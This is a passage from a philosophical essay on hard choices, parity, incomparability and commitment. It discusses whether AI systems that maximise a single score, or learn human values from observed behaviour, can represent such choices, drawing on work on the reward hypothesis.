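Broome holds that the student has definitely made a mistake. Every sharpening puts the safe route above the dangerous one. On some sharpenings the safe route was also better than staying, so he was wrong on Monday. On the others staying was at least as good as the safe route, so it was better than the dangerous one and he was wrong on Tuesday. There is usually no answer as to which day he made the mistake. Broome does not conclude that the student must stay on Tuesday, because the mistake may lie mostly in what he did on Monday.

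Chang thinks that the student need not have made any mistake. In her version, someone gives up a career in banking for one in interior design, then returns to the same banking career without its annual bonus. Chang believes that people must be free to change direction even at a cost, and that hard choices give them this freedom. Earlier, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) held that someone who turns down the better version of an option may not later switch to the worse one, and presented this restriction as the distinctive practical role of parity. She later kept this restriction only for cases where the person has committed to the earlier choice and so created a new reason for it.

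Chang's main objection to the vagueness explanation is that people can settle borderline cases by decree, but not hard comparisons. She imagines that Jack and Jill must each sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile. They can toss a coin, and if they put him in different piles, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack decrees that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decrees that he wasn't, they still have something to argue about.

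Some defenders of vagueness suggest that this happens because people feel uneasy about decrees when the stakes are high, or when they know that equally sensible people would decide differently. Chang replies that the same thing happens when a teacher decrees that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's. Little depends on the answer and the teacher may feel no unease, but the question remains open.

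A better reply is that value words may always be open to argument, even in borderline cases. Chang says this would be a new kind of vagueness, which its defenders would have to explain. That is fair, but asking people to accept a new kind of vagueness is no more demanding than asking them to accept a new relation of value.

### Ignorance

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that even in a hard choice, one option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but people can't find out which. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, observes that writers on hard choices often mention this view but seldom defend it. He argues that it explains the structure of hard choices better than its rivals do. On his account, no further research could remove the ignorance.

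*The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) defends a similar conclusion using the theory that vague words such as "bald" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. It argues that if this theory is true, the options in the small improvement argument are comparable, and no options are on a par. *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (Forrester, 2022) discusses the same connection.

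This explanation is appealing because it keeps the ordinary picture of value, in which each option has a single score. People are just unsure what the scores are. But it implies that there is an exact salary at which a career in banking becomes better than one in interior design. Chang is willing to believe that baldness has an exact boundary, but not that the goodness of a career does.

Chang's own view faces a version of this problem. As the banker's salary rises, banking goes from being worse than interior design to being on a par with it, and then to being better. Either each change happens at an exact dollar, which gives Chang two strange boundaries instead of one, or the boundaries are vague and she needs vagueness as well as parity. The oddity of an exact dollar is therefore a weaker reason to prefer parity than it first seems.

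If the epistemicists are right, a machine that gives each option a single score could describe hard choices correctly. But it might be unable to find the right scores if it learned what is valuable from human judgements, because people can't find them either.

### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains how options compare in terms of what people may reasonably prefer. As Andersson and Herlitz describe his account, one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason allows people to prefer either one. Because people may also lack a preference, Rabinowicz counts up to fifteen possible relations between two options. He later worked on this approach with Alan Hájek.

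This explains how two people in the position of Sartre's student could choose differently after careful thought without either having to think the other had made a mistake, which is hard to explain on the other accounts. The two could still agree that a safe journey is better than a dangerous one, since it is higher in every reasonable ranking.

A computer could store both Broome's and Rabinowicz's accounts as lists of rankings. Broome's rankings are all complete, but some of Rabinowicz's could have gaps where a reasonable person has no preference. Each of Broome's rankings is a way of making the word "better" exact, whereas each of Rabinowicz's is a set of preferences that a reasonable person could have, so someone would also have to specify whose preferences the machine should follow.

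Broome objects that the account doesn't explain what the student did wrong when he turned down the safe route and then took the dangerous one. Rabinowicz doesn't allow the student to prefer staying to the safe route while preferring the dangerous route to staying, because he must also prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, which would make his preferences circular. But the student may have changed his mind overnight, which is not generally irrational. The objection matters less to someone who thinks, as Chang now does, that the student may have done nothing wrong.

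Rabinowicz drew on the philosopher Joshua Gert's earlier challenge to Chang. Gert proposed that "better" means roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". Two options would be on a par if it would not be a mistake to choose either, even after a slight improvement to one of them. Gert argued that if we can define parity this way, we don't need a fourth basic relation.

Chang replied that Gert defines the usual three relations in the same way, so his definition gives no reason to think parity is less real than they are. Physicists can describe every colour by its wavelength, but it doesn't follow that red is less of a colour than blue. She also pointed out that the definition fits incomparable options, since choosing either of those is no mistake. The first reply succeeds, but Gert may still have described correctly how people should treat options that are on a par, and Chang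 herself called his description "roughly right".

Gert also suggested giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single score. One option would be better than another only if its whole range was higher. Suppose one dessert has a range of 3 to 7 and another has a range of 4 to 6. The ranges overlap, so neither dessert is better. But any improved version of the first dessert, however small the improvement, would need a range that started above 7, so it would also be better than the second dessert and the choice would be settled.

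Chang found that under some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows for parity. An option is better if its range is at least as high at both ends and higher at one of them. Options are then on a par only when one range lies inside the other. For example, apple, orange and pineapple juice might have ranges of 3 to 7, 2 to 8 and 1 to 9. Any drink better than both apple and pineapple would then have a range starting at 3 or higher and ending at 9 or higher, so it would also be better than orange. But a mixture of apple and pineapple could taste better than either juice alone without tasting better than orange. The same could be true of mixtures of the other pairs, so giving the juices different ranges would not solve the problem. Chang concludes that ranges can't represent parity properly. A list of rankings can represent the juices, because some rankings can put orange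 above the mixture and others can put orange below it.

The table compares the five explanations. It covers only cases where people have already gathered the ordinary facts about their options, because on any view those facts can make a hard choice easy.

| Explanation | How the options are related | Would more information settle the choice? | Is a coin toss acceptable? | What a machine would need to represent |
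|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | No relation of value holds | No | Yes, according to Chang | Pairs of options with no ranking |
| Parity (Chang) | A fourth relation holds | No | No, according to Chang | A fourth relation, distinct from equality and from a missing ranking |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate whether one is better | No | Yes, according to Chang; on Broome's view, not clearly | Many exact versions of "better" |
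| Ignorance (Schulz) | One is better, or they are equally good, but nobody can tell which | Only information that people may be unable to get | Yes, according to Chang | One score for each option, with uncertainty about it |
| Several permissible rankings (Rabinowicz) | Reasonable people may prefer either | No, though a person's own preferences might | Probably, for someone who has no preference | A list of reasonable rankings, possibly with gaps, and whose to follow |

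### Is a coin toss acceptable?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that tossing a coin is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never when options are on a par. By "intrinsically" she means because of how the options relate to one another, rather than for outside reasons such as saving time. She argues that choosing under uncertainty is like choosing between two black boxes, that incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice, and that if a concept is vague, people may make it exact in whichever way they like. A machine that faced only these three problems could choose at random, so on Chang's view parity is what calls for a new way of involving people.

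The claim about uncertainty is too strong. The comparison with black boxes works only if the person has no reason to favour either box. Someone who is 90% sure that one treatment is better shouldn't toss a coin, and neither should someone who thinks a mistake in one direction would be much worse than in the other. In Chang's example of the baby in the parked car, a parent who isn't sure where the baby is should go back and look. Uncertainty can also be a reason for a machine to involve people, as in the systems Chang mentions that are unsure of their goals and learn about them by interacting with humans.

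Broome's account conflicts with what she says about indeterminacy. He thinks that when it is vague which option is better, it is also vague which one the student may choose. No version of leaving makes both courses definitely permissible, and choosing one of them may come close to being definitely wrong. A coin toss ignores these differences of degree. Broome also thinks the student's choices on Monday and Tuesday can add up to a mistake, which would be just as true if the student had made them by tossing a coin.

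Chang's argument about Jack and Jill doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns judgements, not choices. A coin flip can't make banking a better career than interior design, but a person can use one to choose between them without believing that it shows which is better.

It is also unclear why a coin toss should be wrong when options are on a par. Chang accepts that people may then choose either option. She even allows them to drift, or choose an option for reasons they already have without committing to it. Suppose a coin lands in favour of banking and someone takes the job because it pays well. That person seems to have drifted into banking with the help of a coin. The salary counted in favour of banking all along, so it would not help Chang to reply that the reason must come before the choice.

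The economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is rational as long as no alternative is better. This standard allows someone to choose either of two options that are on a par, and it does not rule out tossing a coin. Chang has argued that meeting this standard is not enough to make a choice rational. Andersson and Herlitz, who discuss this disagreement, suggest that it may be enough in some situations but not in others, which would leave room for a coin toss in some hard choices.

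In *Featured Philosopher* (2015), Chang says that it would be a mistake to choose a career, a home or a spouse by tossing a coin, and infers that such options are not equally good. This is her best evidence, but many people would be just as reluctant to toss a coin between two possible spouses whom they thought exactly equal. Tossing a coin can seem to show that the person doesn't care, however the options compare.

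In a 2026 interview with *Cherwell*, Ruth Chang makes the same claim about two desserts. The intuition is much weaker there, and many people would happily toss a coin to choose a dessert. Reuter and Messerli likewise found that people were more willing to toss a coin over a short stay abroad than over a long one. If parity made tossing a coin wrong, it should be wrong for desserts and short stays too.

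The importance of a choice seems to explain these reactions better than parity does. Chang would call importance an outside reason, but defenders of all five explanations can accept it. Whichever explanation is correct, designers who took importance seriously would have a machine consult the student about leaving his mother, and might reasonably let the machine toss a coin between the pie and the sorbet.

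## How a person can decide when no option is best

A person who concludes that neither of two options is better still has to choose. She could pick one arbitrarily, end up with one without much thought, commit to one, or keep deliberating. Which of these is appropriate depends partly on whether she thinks a rational choice requires more reason than there is for the alternative or only enough reason.

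### Picking and drifting

Picking means selecting arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser suggested in 1977 that rational people pick when their options are equally good, like identical tins on a shelf. *Hard Choices* calls arbitrary selection between incomparable options "plumping". Someone who plumps has reached no conclusion about how her options compare, whereas someone who picks has at least concluded that they are equal.

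When options are on a par, Chang says, people should either commit or drift. A student drifts into law if she chooses it because it is safe, is easy to get into, or would please her parents, but doesn't put herself behind any of these features. Chang suspects that law schools are full of drifters. Drifting isn't irrational, but a drifter passes up the chance to give herself a further reason for the life she leads.

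Joseph Raz gives the will a more modest role, letting it settle what reasons leave open. He starts from the belief, which Tenenbaum (2024) calls popular in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, that reasons often support several responses, none more than the others. In Raz's example, someone can have a pear or a banana, the two are incomparable, and she wants the pear. He thinks wanting the pear makes it rational to choose it once her reasons have failed to settle the matter, although he doesn't think wanting something is normally a reason to have it.

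Chang replies that the desire either mattered from the start or it didn't. If it did, it should have made the pear better, and Raz is counting it twice. If it didn't, he has swapped the original question for a new one in which desires count.

Raz's view looks better if a person's desire only explains which permissible fruit she takes. The pear's nice taste gives her a good reason to eat it, and she has no stronger reason to eat the banana. That seems enough to make choosing the pear rational. Chang wants a fuller account because she thinks people facing hard choices sometimes rightly conclude that they have *most* reason to take one option. Her theory of commitment is meant to explain how this is possible.

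### How a commitment creates reasons

Chang distinguishes two kinds of reasons by where they come from. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the fact that a job pays well. Will-based reasons exist because the person has willed some fact to be a reason for her. Someone choosing between law and philosophy can use both kinds:

1. She compares the careers on her given reasons. If these favour one career, she should choose it, and no act of will can change that.
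2. If the careers are on a par, her given reasons have run out. She may then put her will behind a feature of one career, such as the financial security of law.
3. That security was already a given reason to choose law. It is now a will-based reason as well.
4. Counting both kinds of reasons, she may now have most reason to become a lawyer.

Another person with the same options could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so have most reason to become a philosopher.

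A commitment also changes what someone has reason to do later. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines a woman whose on-and-off boyfriend, Harry, is in hospital. He is heavily sedated, his bedpan is full and no nurse is in sight. If she hasn't committed to Harry, she may think the bedpan is the nurses' problem, but if she has, the full bedpan may give her a reason to empty it. By committing to him, she has willed his interests to be reasons for her, and new occasions to act on them keep arising.

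Her commitment can also lead to new given reasons. If she acts like someone who would give Harry a kidney, he may come to rely on her, and letting him down could then be wrong. These reasons can outlast the commitment, as in Chang's example of alimony.

Chang allows people to create reasons in one other case, when their given reasons favour one option by an indeterminate amount. Suppose Harry's girlfriend is a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and the anaesthetic for a kidney donation would dull her creativity. Her given reasons favour keeping the kidney. If she commits to Harry, she gains a reason to donate it, which narrows the gap but cannot make her reasons favour donating overall.

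Chang compares willing a reason to giving a word a meaning. A philosophy teacher can decide to call clear, interesting and insightful papers "glig", and from then on that is what she means by the word. Chang reaches this view partly by ruling out alternatives. A commitment to Harry can't just be a belief that he is wonderful, since other people could believe that on the same evidence without committing to him. It also can't be an intention to give him a kidney, because intending to do something doesn't by itself create a reason to do it.

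In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that social practices, moral principles, human interests and values cannot adequately explain the power to create reasons by an act of will. Ruling these out supports her own explanation only if people have such a power, which a critic could doubt. The critic could say that the new reasons come from the couple's shared history and Harry's reliance on his partner, so no special power of the will is necessary.

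### Objections to commitment

Chang holds that willing can create reasons, but that these will-based reasons can never overturn given reasons that are already decisive. She uses this limit to answer the worry that people could will themselves a justification for anything. The philosopher Jerry Cohen raised this problem for Christine Korsgaard, who holds that all practical reasons come from the will. He asked what stops a Mafioso from willing himself sufficient reason to shoot a rival in the kneecaps. Chang replies that the Mafioso's given reasons already count decisively against shooting. She accepts that he may have more reason to shoot than he had before, but not enough.

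This deals with wrongful acts, but not with bad reasons for acceptable ones. In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Schaab (2019) imagines a woman torn between banking and painting. She wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be a reason for banking. Becoming a banker isn't wrong, and her given reasons don't settle the choice, so on Chang's theory this reason could settle it. Chang does limit what people can will. She says that, as a matter of logic, wearing red shoes can't normally count in favour of donating a kidney. But this limit doesn't obviously rule out the woman's reason, which isn't illogical in that way. A stricter limit would help, under which people could commit only to features that already count in an option's favour, as financial security does.

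A more basic objection is that committing to an option looks as arbitrary as picking one. If the student has no more reason to commit to law than to philosophy, her commitment seems as arbitrary as a coin toss. If she has more reason to commit to law, the two careers were not on a par.

Chang answers that we can use reasons to assess the activity of committing, even if they don't guide what a person commits to. The student may have a given reason to commit to something, such as gaining control over her life instead of leaving it to a coin toss. But it makes no sense to ask for her reason to will one thing rather than another, just as it makes no sense to ask why "glig" should mean one thing rather than another.

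That is consistent, but it concedes most of the objection. Stipulating a meaning arbitrarily is harmless because little depends on it, but much depends on the choice of a career. The better defence of commitment is that committing to law gives someone more reason to be a lawyer than she had before, whereas merely picking it does not. Even so, she could toss a coin to decide which career to commit to, and it is hard to see why that commitment would be worth less.

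Schaab questions whether commitments have any force. Chang says that people can undo a commitment by ceasing to will it, even a moment after making it. Schaab objects that someone who acts against her commitment may have dropped it, so she can never be at fault for breaking it. A reason that nobody can fail to follow doesn't guide anyone. The bad effects of letting Harry down don't solve this, because they explain only why she would be at fault for betraying his expectations, not for breaking her commitment.

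On Schaab's own account, a person who commits holds herself accountable, much as if she had made herself a promise. She can violate the commitment until she releases herself from it. This fits experience better, because someone may reproach herself for neglecting a philosophy career she is still committed to, but need not if she has deliberately changed careers. The account makes a commitment an obligation to oneself, which is a stronger claim than Chang intended and than some people will accept about a choice of career.

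Sceptics may also suspect that people who seem to create reasons are only discovering what they already valued. A student who visits a law firm and feels at home there may have learned something about herself. If so, her options were never on a par, because law was the better career for her all along and she did not know it.

Chang distinguishes committing from valuing with the example of an unhappy wife who despises her husband and sees no special value in the marriage, but may still be committed to him. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, adds that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach, and that passive facts about their psychology don't plausibly explain the difference. *Hard Choices* also cites neuroscience suggesting that the brain works differently when people follow external reasons than when they choose by some internal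 state.

Some apparent commitments are probably discoveries of what a person already wanted. Both involve an internal state, and differences in temperament could explain why people suit different careers. The two are even harder to tell apart if, as Chang allows, people can commit unconsciously and realise it only later, perhaps in therapy. The case that people create reasons by committing is strongest when someone has thought hard about both careers, finds nothing further to learn about herself, and still commits to one.

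### Deliberating further

People often keep weighing their options after they have concluded that neither is better, and Tenenbaum thinks they are sometimes required to. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early. After hearing about each colleague's situation in detail, she has always concluded that retiring and staying were unranked, or "incommensurable" in his terminology. Now she faces the same choice, and she has no reason to think she is different from her colleagues, so she is practically certain that her own options are unranked too. Yet it would be bizarre for her to choose without deliberating.

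This is puzzling, because Mary already seems to know that she may do either. Chang could say that she still has to decide what to commit to. Tenenbaum replies that Mary couldn't deliberate about that by weighing given reasons, because those reasons have already failed to settle the choice. But people in her position seem to keep weighing given reasons, thinking about money, students and grandchildren just as they did before they concluded that neither option was better.

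Tenenbaum's explanation relies on what he calls the Kantian condition, that a rational person makes the right choice for the reasons that make it right. Suppose a menu offers asparagus soup, which is tasty and healthy; raw broccoli, which is healthier but not tasty; and cheese soufflé, which is tastier but unhealthy. A diner can rationally order the soup because she wants a meal that is both tasty and healthy. But if she orders it only for its taste, she has made a mistake, because the soufflé is tastier.

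Mary can therefore conclude from her experience only that there are good grounds on which she could retire, not that her own grounds are good. Suppose she retires to spend more time with her family in Minnesota. She has been deleting emails from the administration, so she doesn't know that she could move there, keep her job and have more money. Given what she wants, staying in the job would be better. If she retired to write a novel instead, retiring could be justified, because even the flexible job would not leave her enough time.

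Deliberation can improve a choice without ranking the options. Mary has to work out what she would be retiring for and check whether staying would serve that purpose better. The more ways there are to carry out a choice, the more there is to check, which is probably why deciding whether to retire calls for deliberation and choosing a dessert usually doesn't.

A defender of standard decision theory could get the same result by describing the options more finely. "Retiring to write" and "retiring to see the family" would be separate options, and Mary would compare each with staying. Tenenbaum replies that the list would soon become unmanageable. It would, but Mary has the same practical problem on his account, since she can always specify her plans in more detail.

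To defend the Kantian condition, Tenenbaum imagines Jeri, who follows a planner's instructions about where to live, whom to marry and when to divorce. The planner reasons better than Jeri but explains very little. Tenenbaum thinks something is seriously wrong with this life even if every instruction is right. If understanding one's choices were just one good among many, a skilled enough planner could make up for its absence, but he doubts that any planner could. This intuition is strong for marriage and much weaker for matters people gladly leave to an accountant. The example leaves open whether a machine could commit for someone like Jeri.

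A person still has to stop deliberating at some point. Mary may find that writing a novel is a good reason to retire and that supervising students is a good reason to stay. She then has to pick, drift or commit.

### A series of permissible swaps

Each of these responses can go wrong over a series of choices. Take the person for whom apple pie with cream is better than plain pie, while the sorbet is unranked with both:

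1. She has the pie with cream, and a waiter offers to swap it for the sorbet. Neither is better, so she may accept.
2. She now has the sorbet, and the waiter offers to swap it for the plain pie. Neither is better, so she may accept again.

She has ended up with plain pie when she could have kept the pie with cream. If she pays 50 cents to have cream added, the waiter can start again, and after ten rounds she is $5 poorer and her dessert is no better than the one she started with. Broome's student followed the same pattern with his two routes to England.

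If she knows both offers are coming, she can avoid the problem by planning ahead. She can keep the pie with cream, swap once and keep the sorbet, or swap twice and get the plain pie. Swapping twice is worse than not swapping, so she rules it out and follows one of the other plans. *why not subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar rule, called the Caprice Rule, to pizza. Someone with a mushroom pizza can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. The rule tells her to make at least the first trade, so that she never ends up with mushroom. Her preferences can stay incomplete, but she must look ahead for the rule to work.

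If the second offer is a surprise, she has to consider what she gave up earlier instead, and refuse the plain pie because she traded away a better one. It seems odd that her earlier pie should matter, since a diner who ordered sorbet in the first place may swap it for plain pie, and the two diners now have exactly the same options.

The best answer is that people can assess a series of choices as well as each choice in it. Swapping one option for another and back again may be just a change of mind if it happens once, but doing so ten times, at a cost of 50 cents each time, is harder to excuse, even though each swap was permissible on its own. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a sequence of choices involving a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. His solution suggests that what people are permitted to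 choose depends on their preferences in a more complicated way than philosophers usually assume.

Commitment helps in a different way. If the diner commits to the sorbet's tartness when she accepts it, she may then have most reason to keep it and refuse the plain pie. But on Chang's account she can drop the commitment before the waiter returns. Chang distinguishes commitments from what decision theorists call resolute choices, which protect people from losing money in this way by binding them to a plan. Commitment is a little firmer in Schaab's version, because the diner would have to release herself from it first. Drifting and picking offer no protection unless she also follows a plan. The costs of retraining and moving house probably deter people from leaving a career and then returning to it more than any theory of rationality does.

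### Hare's puzzle of the hidden bonus

Unranked options cause a different problem when people don't know which option is which. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers people who have no preference between two things and would still have none if either came with a small bonus. Tenenbaum illustrates the puzzle with someone who has time to save only one of two boxes from a fire. One contains a portrait of her grandmother and the other her son's graduation yearbook, and the two are unranked for her. A $100 bill is attached to one of the boxes.

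If she knows that the money is on the box with the portrait, she may still save the yearbook. But suppose she can't remember which item is in which box. Then it seems she must take the box with the money, since she has no reason to prefer the other. Yet she knows that if she could remember, she would be free to leave the money behind, whichever box it was on.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, describes a donor who wants to deliver cash to either a meals programme for the homeless or an arts programme in a poor school. The two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor doesn't know which is where and thinks each arrangement equally likely. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and the donor could give him a lift. Schoenfield argues that the donor is still free to go west and pass up the chance to help him.

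| | If the meals programme is east | If the arts programme is east |
|---|---|---|
| Go east | Meals, plus the lift | Arts, plus the lift |
| Go west | Arts | Meals |

A person can handle parity by scoring the outcomes with many different methods and counting one outcome as better only if every method agrees. Suppose one method gives meals 10 points, arts 6 and the lift 1. Going east then has an expected score of ½ × 11 + ½ × 7 = 9, and going west has an expected score of ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. If another method gives meals 6 and arts 10, the expected scores are again 9 and 8. East scores higher under every method because the lift always adds something. According to Schoenfield, every decision theory that philosophers had endorsed for such cases required people to do what all the scoring methods recommend, so each theory required the donor to go east.

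Schoenfield objects by comparing the options within each column. If the meals programme is east, the donor is choosing between arts and meals plus a lift. If the arts programme is east, the choice is between meals and arts plus a lift. Neither option is better in either case, so the donor already knows that going east will not produce a better outcome than going west.

Schoenfield's constraint, called LINK, covers choices in which only the value of the outcomes matters:

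- If you are certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, you must choose it.
- If you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either.

LINK therefore allows the donor to go west. Schoenfield defends LINK on the grounds that the purpose of expected value is to help people who lack information achieve what they care about. Requiring someone to maximise expected value when she knows that this won't lead to anything better would be like a doctor insisting on spinach over kale when neither is healthier.

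Hare argues that the donor should go east because every reason to go west is also a reason to go east, and the lift is an extra reason to go east. Schoenfield replies that the donor could go west to help *whichever* charity is there, which is not a reason to go east. She also says that reasons don't always combine by simple addition, and that people may feel they should go east only because a small bonus usually settles a choice when they don't know which option is which.

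The reply about "whichever charity is there" seems weak, because the donor doesn't care about helping the western charity as such. Tenenbaum's Kantian condition explains why this matters. In the fire, someone who knows where the yearbook is can leave the money behind for the sake of the yearbook. If she doesn't know, the box without the money offers her only a 50% chance of saving the yearbook, while the other box offers the same chance and $100. She would have had a good reason to leave the money in either case, but the reason depends on which case she is in, and she can't act on a reason without knowing whether it applies.

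This favours taking the money and giving the lift, but it requires rejecting LINK. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also supports these choices, arguing that people should compare gambles by their overall chances of good outcomes even when some outcomes are unranked. By that standard east is better, since it offers the same chances of helping each charity and also gives the traveller a lift. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for people with such ambivalent preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

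The puzzle does not arise if hard choices are always cases of ignorance, because LINK allows a theory to require the lift when one charity may be better. According to Schoenfield, the puzzle remains if hard choices are cases of vagueness. The donor would still be certain that neither outcome was definitely better, yet she should still go east on every way of making "better" precise.

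## Whether machines that maximise a score can represent a hard choice

Schoenfield's donor could cope with two charities that are on a par by scoring them in many ways. Engineers usually give a machine one way of scoring outcomes, its objective function. A single score for each option can't represent the three judgements in the dessert example, so some philosophers conclude that AI cannot make hard choices.

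### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a machine gives every dessert a score and treats one dessert as better than another exactly when its score is higher. Call the plain pie A, the sorbet B and the pie with cream A+. The person's three judgements about them then lead to a contradiction:

1. Neither A nor B is better, so neither has the higher score, and their scores are equal.
2. A+ is better than A, so A+ has a higher score than A.
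3. A+ therefore has a higher score than B, so the machine treats A+ as better than B, which the person denied.

No set of scores fits all three judgements, whether engineers choose the scores by hand or a program learns them from data. If the pie and the sorbet both score 7 and the cream adds 0.1, the pie with cream beats the sorbet. If the sorbet scores 7.05 instead, it beats the plain pie. If the cream adds nothing, the two pies score the same.

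An engineer could make the scores fit all three judgements by ignoring small differences, but then two noticeable improvements to one option would always settle the choice. Suppose one dessert counts as better only if it scores more than 1 point higher, and the plain pie scores 7, the sorbet 7.6 and the pie with cream 8.2. Because the sorbet doesn't count as better than the plain pie, it can score at most 1 point more. Each change that makes the pie better must add more than 1 point, so two such changes put the pie more than 1 point above the sorbet. Two improvements may always be enough to settle a choice between desserts, but someone who can't decide between law and philosophy could easily be unmoved by two pay rises in a row.

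The proof assumes that the three judgements are true, so it fails if hard choices are cases of ignorance, as Schulz thinks. If one of the other explanations is right, a single score misdescribes the options.

### The argument for a hard limit on AI

Goodman uses this result to argue that there is a "hard limit" on AI. He focuses on machine learning, in which a program learns from data. In supervised learning, training adjusts the program to reduce the error in its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Both methods need an objective function. Goodman says we shouldn't expect AI to resolve a hard choice, because no single number can represent the options in one. Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". Goodman replies that if Chang is right, hard choices will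 remain unsolved.

How engineers train a machine doesn't settle what the machine can represent. The score used in training measures how good the machine's answers are, which need not be how good the options are. Suppose a program looks at pairs of desserts and labels each pair "first better", "second better", "equal" or "unranked". Its trainers give it 1 point for every label that matches a person's judgement. The program maximises this single score by labelling the plain pie and the sorbet "unranked", and doing the same for the sorbet and the pie with cream. The proof applies to machines that score the options themselves, like the self-driving car's planner, but not to everything that engineers train with a score.

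Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that such a program would need unusual data. Which of two things is better depends on how good each one is, just as which of two people is taller depends on their heights. But whether two things are on a par, like whether two people love each other, can't be worked out from their separate features. The training data would therefore have to describe pairs of options. A set of 1,000 options needs only 1,000 scores but forms 499,500 pairs. This is a practical difficulty and not a hard limit, because a program can generalise from the pairs in its training data.

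Goodman also criticises inverse reinforcement learning, a method for giving machines the right goals. The machine observes what a person does and infers what reward function the person seems to be maximising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building safe AI on this basis. His machine would aim to realise human values, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from people's choices.

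Goodman objects that people have nothing like a reward function for the machine to find. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, standard theory implies that she thinks the pie is at least as good and that she would also take pie with cream over sorbet. Neither conclusion is reliable if the desserts are on a par. And if Alice creates a reason by committing to the pie, that reason did not exist before she chose, so the machine could not have learned it from her earlier behaviour.

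As evidence, Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who report that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. For example, people may rank two things one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing each. This suggests that people lack stable scores, but it is not evidence of parity, because someone who reverses a ranking has expressed a clear preference both times.

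Behaviour may also reveal more than Goodman allows. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose the better option more often, but not always. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two options, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

Suppose Alice takes plain pie over sorbet half the time, pie with cream over sorbet half the time, and pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time. The first two results imply that all three desserts have the same score, but the third implies that the cream adds about 2.9 points. No scores fit all three results, so a machine that checked its model against the data could detect that Alice isn't choosing by a single score. It still couldn't determine whether she found the desserts unranked or was just unsure about them. Goodman's objection is strongest for the choices that matter most, such as choosing a career, because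 the machine would need to see many choices and people make these only once or twice.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Goodman claims that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. "Cannot" might mean that a machine can't represent a choice as hard, which the proof establishes for machines that give each option one score. It might mean that a machine can't find the best option, but people can't either when there isn't one. Or it might mean that a machine can't create a reason for an option by committing to it. That claim depends on Chang's theory of the will, and facts about objective functions don't support it.

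On any of these readings, a machine can still select an option. If it can't represent the choice as hard, it will select one without any sign that the choice was hard.

The claim that machines should not make hard choices therefore needs a separate argument. Goodman says that hard choices give people the opportunity to decide who they are, and that some of them, such as how to define fairness in a hiring algorithm, require people to commit to a view of what matters. He calls delegating these choices "unconscionable". Both reasons would apply equally to a machine that represented parity perfectly. They are also weak reasons against letting a machine choose between holidays in Italy and Ethiopia, a choice Goodman counts as hard.

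### The reward hypothesis

Computer scientists have debated a similar question since 2004, when Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that a machine receives over time. In 2021, Sutton and three colleagues suggested that maximising reward could also account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputed their view and argued against relying on a single number.

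In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that many tasks can't be expressed as a single reward if they involve balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, or keeping certain possibilities open, such as always being able to return to the start. Their later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), shows that a task with several objectives reduces to one reward only if a fixed weighted sum of the objectives expresses it.

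Suppose a truck takes one load of food a day to either of two villages, and the aim is to maximise the amount received by the village that gets less. The truck should divide its deliveries evenly. But suppose the reward for each delivery depends only on where the truck goes that day, not on its earlier deliveries. If a load earns the same reward in both villages, every schedule has the same total reward, and if it earns more in one village, the truck maximises the total by always going there.

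This limit differs from the one in the dessert example because Skalse and Abate assume that a task ranks every pair of policies, or ways of behaving. They also require the reward to rank all the policies correctly. They note that if the reward only has to make one particular policy come out best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. A designer who has already decided what a machine should do in a hard choice can therefore get it to do that, but the reward will still misrepresent how the alternatives compare.

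Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, dealt with unranked options more directly. They neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis, but worked out what would make it true. On their interpretation, it holds if and only if preferences over a machine's possible histories meet five conditions:

1. **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
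2. **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. **Continuity.** If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
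5. **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

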